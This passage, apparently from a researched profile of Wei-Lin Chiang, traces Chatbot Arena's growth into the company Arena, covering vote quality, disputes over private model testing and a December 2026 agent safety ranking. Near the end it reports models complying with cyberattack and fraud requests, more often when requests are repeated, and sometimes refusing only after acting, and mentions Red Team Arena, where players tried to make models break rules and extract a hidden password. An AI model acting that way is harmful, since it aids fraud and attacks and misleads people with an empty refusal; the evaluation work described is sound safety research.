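| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% | 76% | 83% and 89% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the disagreement between the crowd and experts to voters missing factual errors. But the test was easy, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever was judging. Leaving out ties, if the crowd and an expert had each voted at random but picked GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did, they would still have agreed about 73% to 75% of the time in battles against Llama-2-13B, and 67% to 71% in battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The measured agreement was not much higher, except with one expert on the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles. The crowd and the experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo by a wide margin, which is better evidence for the ranking. The test included no battles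 between closely matched models, which are the hardest to rank correctly.

The results also depended on the mix of questions users asked. The researchers had GPT-4 judge responses from an earlier version of GPT-4 and from Llama-2-70B, an open model, to 30 prompts from each of several topics. The earlier GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that the votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

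Some voters may not have been trying to judge. The researchers tested a way to detect them on 25 people who had typed nonsense or the same message over and over, and 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, the method caught 13 of the first group and missed the other 12, and it wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

### Chiang's case for voting

The Latent Space interviewers asked why the team hadn't written another fixed set of questions, which would have been much easier than running a website. Chiang answered that many requests to chatbots, such as writing an email or a story, have no single correct answer. People also find it hard to give an answer an absolute score but can more easily choose the better of two.

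He didn't think voting could replace fixed tests, because it is slower and more expensive, and developers need quick results while building a model. So the group had also worked on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a later test that uses difficult prompts from the Arena and a language model as judge. He also said that no single leaderboard suits everyone, because models have different strengths, and that the team had therefore added separate rankings for areas such as coding and mathematics.

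One of the interviewers objected that people tend to prefer longer answers, whether or not they are better. Angelopoulos replied that the team could add differences in length and formatting to the regression, which would estimate their effect separately and remove it from the ratings. The site already offered this as an option, but Angelopoulos was reluctant to make it the default because that would impose the team's opinion on users. The interviewer pointed out that having no opinion is an opinion too. The adjustment also can't correct for who votes, and Angelopoulos said, "We represent the people that come and vote."

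### Who built the Arena

Some company profiles describe Chiang and Angelopoulos as the creators of Chatbot Arena. Quinn calls them that at the start of the Felicis profile, but later writes that Angelopoulos joined a project already under way. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that he joined "a couple months in" to work on the statistics.

Zheng and Sheng shared first authorship of the launch announcement, and Chiang was third author. Zheng and Sheng were also among the five main contributors to the update a week later, in which Chiang was thanked for feedback. His role seems to have grown after that. In December 2023 he presented the project at National Taiwan University, where his former supervisor Chih-Jen Lin hosted the talk. He and Zheng shared first authorship of the 2024 paper, and Chiang was the contact for questions about it.

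Traffic to Chatbot Arena fell after the launch, and Chiang recalled that at one point the project was "almost done", since a leaderboard is useless without votes. He credited its recovery partly to luck and partly to growing competition between AI companies, which all wanted to rank first. In July 2024, the team presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning and reported more than 1.5 million votes on over 100 models. Many of the students had moved on by then or soon would. Zheng and Sheng turned to SGLang, a system for running language models, while Chiang and Angelopoulos stayed with the Arena.

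## LMArena and Arena, 2024 to 2026: from student project to company

### Why Chiang stayed

Chatbot Arena had already served its purpose as research when the other students left, but tens of thousands of people still used it each month. Chiang and Angelopoulos had to choose between winding it down and working on it full time. Chiang told Quinn that he dropped his earlier research entirely. In the spring of 2024, friends noticed that he took his laptop to every meal so he could get the site back online if it broke. He and Angelopoulos worked such long hours that they moved in together.

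Chiang stayed because he thought the companies making the models could not do this job themselves. He thought that he and his colleagues could be "an academic voice for measuring models for the community", and that this role would last.

That belief grew stronger after OpenAI's researchers brought an unreleased model to the site for testing in spring 2024. Angelopoulos recalled that traffic grew about tenfold after the model's release. To Chiang, the episode showed that OpenAI cared about the leaderboard. "It wasn't just a research project anymore," he said. The model was almost certainly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Quinn identifies it as an early version of "ChatGPT 4", but GPT-4 had been on the leaderboard since May 2023, and Chiang told Latent Space in autumn 2024 that the private GPT tests had taken place "this year".

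### Leaving LMSYS and forming a company

In September 2024, Chiang and Angelopoulos moved the site away from LMSYS and renamed it LMArena, which they called a graduation. A day after the announcement, Angelopoulos told the Latent Space podcast that people had come to think of LMSYS and Chatbot Arena as the same thing, which was unfair to the group's other projects. He said the team was not trying "to make a buck" and asked listeners for help with everything from statistical theory to back-end programming, because an academic lab was not equipped to run such a site.

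They incorporated LMArena in April 2025, with Angelopoulos as chief executive, Chiang as chief technology officer and Stoica as chairman. Stoica had already co-founded several companies, including Databricks and Anyscale. He also served for a time as LMArena's head of machine learning.

Angelopoulos told Quinn that without a company they would have been "resource-starved", unable to hire the best people or pay for evaluation on that scale, and that the site would probably not have survived. This is the founders' account, published by one of their investors, but it fits what Angelopoulos had said about the lab's limits before the company existed. Another investor had made the decision easier. Anjney Midha of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a legal entity and gave the project grants before the founders had committed to a company, according to *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a later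 Latent Space interview with Angelopoulos.

In May 2025, LMArena raised $100 million at a valuation of about $600 million. Andreessen Horowitz led the round with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, according to the research firm Sacra. In September 2025, LMArena began selling AI labs and other businesses detailed evaluations of how their models perform with the site's users. It raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) by Cooley, its law firm. Annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay by use instead of subscribing, so this income could fall quickly. In October 2026, the company, by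 then called Arena, raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

### The case for private testing

AI companies can test several unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names, then publish the one that scores best. In 2024, the Latent Space interviewers asked whether this let companies game the leaderboard, and the two founders answered in different ways.

Chiang said he wanted the site to help the public compare models and to help the companies building them, which had trouble evaluating their own work. He said this was why the team worked with those companies. He did not discuss whether picking the best version of a model would inflate its score.

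If a company tests five equally good versions of a model, luck will push some scores above the true value and others below it, so the highest score will probably be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Angelopoulos said that simulations had shown the effect to be small with five versions. The team could also allow for it by calculating the winner's margin of error at 99% confidence instead of 95%, which would make it wider, but it didn't do so. His main argument was that people keep voting after a model's release. If a score is 12 points too high after 3,000 votes, it will on average be 6 points too high after 6,000 votes and about one point too high after 30,000.

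This correction comes after the launch, when a high score is worth most. It also assumes that the company releases the version it tested.

### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Meta broke that assumption in April 2025, when it announced its Llama 4 models with a second-place Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The score belonged to an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. LMArena updated its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

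A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and others at universities including Stanford, Princeton and MIT. In November 2024, Cohere's researchers had asked the Arena team why one of their models appeared in so few battles, and in those discussions they learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of their models.

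Singh and colleagues combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private models, they also collected 5,800 random battles from the site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. The version of the paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, still gave the count of 27.

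The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they estimated the benefit in two other ways. One was to simulate a family of models whose scores averaged 1,200. According to the paper's main text, picking the best of 20 versions gained about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for only 10.

The other was a test on the site itself, in which they submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points.

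Private testing also gave companies more data, because each version they submitted received prompts from real users. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. Models from Google and OpenAI also appeared more often, taking part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

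To test how much such data might help, the team fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. This suggests that a model can learn to please Arena's users without becoming much better in general.

### LMArena's reply

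LMArena responded in an unsigned post, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It gives the company's position and does not show which parts came from Chiang.

LMArena wrote that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also objected that the experiment with training data used Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, and so was not direct evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues considered Arena-Hard a good stand-in because its rankings closely match the Arena's.

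Some of the dispute over data came from how open models were counted. LMArena said that open models had 40.9% of battles and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. The paper's estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. But this total doesn't show whether LMArena treated individual developers equally. LMArena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable.

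The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as more votes were cast. A rough calculation supports this for versions that are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of five such ratings would on average be about 7 points too high, the best of 27 about 13 and the best of 50 about 14. Ties would make these figures somewhat smaller.

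Singh and colleagues got a larger gain because the versions in their simulation differed in quality. LMArena replied that Singh's team had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily, and that a company that finds a better model this way deserves its higher score. That is reasonable if the model is better in general. But versions of a model often have different strengths, and a company that tests 27 of them can pick the one whose style Arena voters like most. New votes won't remove that advantage, because voters prefer that style. With Llama 4, the version tuned for voters differed substantially from the one the company released.

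The test with two identical models doesn't establish a large effect either. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap was due to chance. However, a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained several places. The paper therefore makes a strong case that private testing was unequal and open to abuse, but it doesn't show how many points any company gained.

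Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. They also asked it to remove open and closed models at equal rates and to list every removal. They had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list had 47. LMArena did not agree to publish every score or to limit private versions. It promised to mark retired models clearly and to state explicitly that all developers could test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, the winning version's score would be labeled "provisional" until that version had received 2,000 votes after release. This would correct for luck in a high score, but not for the developer's choice of a version that suited the voters.

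By March 2026, Arena required any model scored on its public leaderboard to be the exact version its maker released, according to a published summary of an interview with the founders. It had also made style control the default, which adjusts the main ranking for long answers and heavy formatting. Angelopoulos had been reluctant to do this in 2024. Both changes make it harder to win with a version built only for Arena.

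### Ranking paying customers

In that interview, TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026), Rebecca Bellan of the Equity podcast mainly asked Chiang and Angelopoulos whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. This newer objection arose once the company had a product to sell. TechCrunch described the ranked companies as Arena's "backers", but they seem to be customers rather than shareholders, since the investors Arena names on its careers page are venture capital firms and UC Investments.

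The founders' answer was what they called structural neutrality. According to the summary, which doesn't separate Chiang's words from Angelopoulos's, no company can pay to join the public leaderboard, move up it or be removed from it. Scores are calculated from users' votes with public code. Company staff also look for bots and biased voters, partly by studying voting patterns and mouse clicks.

Public code lets outsiders check Arena's calculations, but it gives them less insight into the decisions that Singh and colleagues criticised, such as how often each model appears and when the company retires it. Arena has a financial interest in making those decisions in ways that keep large customers happy, though there is no evidence that it has changed a ranking for one of them.

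Paying customers may also gain an advantage even if Arena doesn't favour them, because they get detailed information about what its users like. The Next Web reported that Angelopoulos sees Arena competing "for the same dollar" as companies like Scale AI and Surge, which supply human feedback for improving models. A lab could use Arena's paid analysis to improve its models in ways that raise their rank on the free leaderboard. Users would benefit too if their votes reflect what they need, but smaller developers might struggle to afford the same analysis.

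Chiang originally wanted to be an academic voice independent of the AI labs. The company still offers its leaderboard for free and releases some of its data, but part of its income now comes from businesses whose models it ranks.

### From chatbots to agents

LMArena added separate rankings for images, video, search and web development after it left LMSYS. Chiang had wanted to expand the site beyond conversation for some time. In 2024, Angelopoulos told Latent Space that it would be fantastic to run code on the site, and Chiang added, "We want to do it."

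Arena launched Agent Mode around May 2026. Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Sacra reported that about a month after the launch, people were exchanging five million messages a month with them. In October 2026, the company published an Alignment Index covering 27 models and more than 90,000 sessions.

On December 3, it followed this with its first ranking of agent safety, described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Votes are a poor way to measure safety, since someone who asks for help with a fraud will probably prefer the model that provides it. The new ranking works differently:

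1. Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy.
2. It gave each request to 15 open-weight models, five times each, in a sandbox with no internet connection or access to real accounts.
3. Other AI models judged whether each run had actually helped with the request.

On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%.

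Repeating a request made compliance more likely. Over five attempts, the average rate rose to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash's rose to 68.3%. If that model had been equally likely to comply with every request, at least one of five independent attempts would have succeeded about 95% of the time. The lower rate of 68.3% suggests that it refused some requests fairly consistently.

The models complied in 26.9% of runs that they began by using a tool, but in only 2.1% of those that they began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking some action, so a written refusal did not show that it had done nothing harmful.

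Arena called the ranking a preview. The company had not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and no person was there to push back when a model refused. The AI judges may also make the same kinds of systematic errors that Chiang and his colleagues studied in 2023.

凤凰网科技 credited the ranking to Arena as a whole, so Chiang's part in it is unclear. He had discussed related work in the 2024 interview with Latent Space, when the team was building Red Team Arena, a site where people competed to make models break their rules. He mentioned the idea of hiding a password in a model's instructions and having players try to steal it.

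### Chiang's position in 2026

In early December 2026, Arena listed Chiang as co-founder and chief technology officer. Angelopoulos gives most of the interviews about the company's statistics and business, and little is public about how he and Chiang divide the work.

It is also unclear whether Chiang finished his doctorate. The Next Web called both founders postdoctoral researchers in June 2026, which would mean he had. But Berkeley's list of *Ph.D. Dissertations* for 2026 did not include him that month, and a search found no dissertation from 2025.
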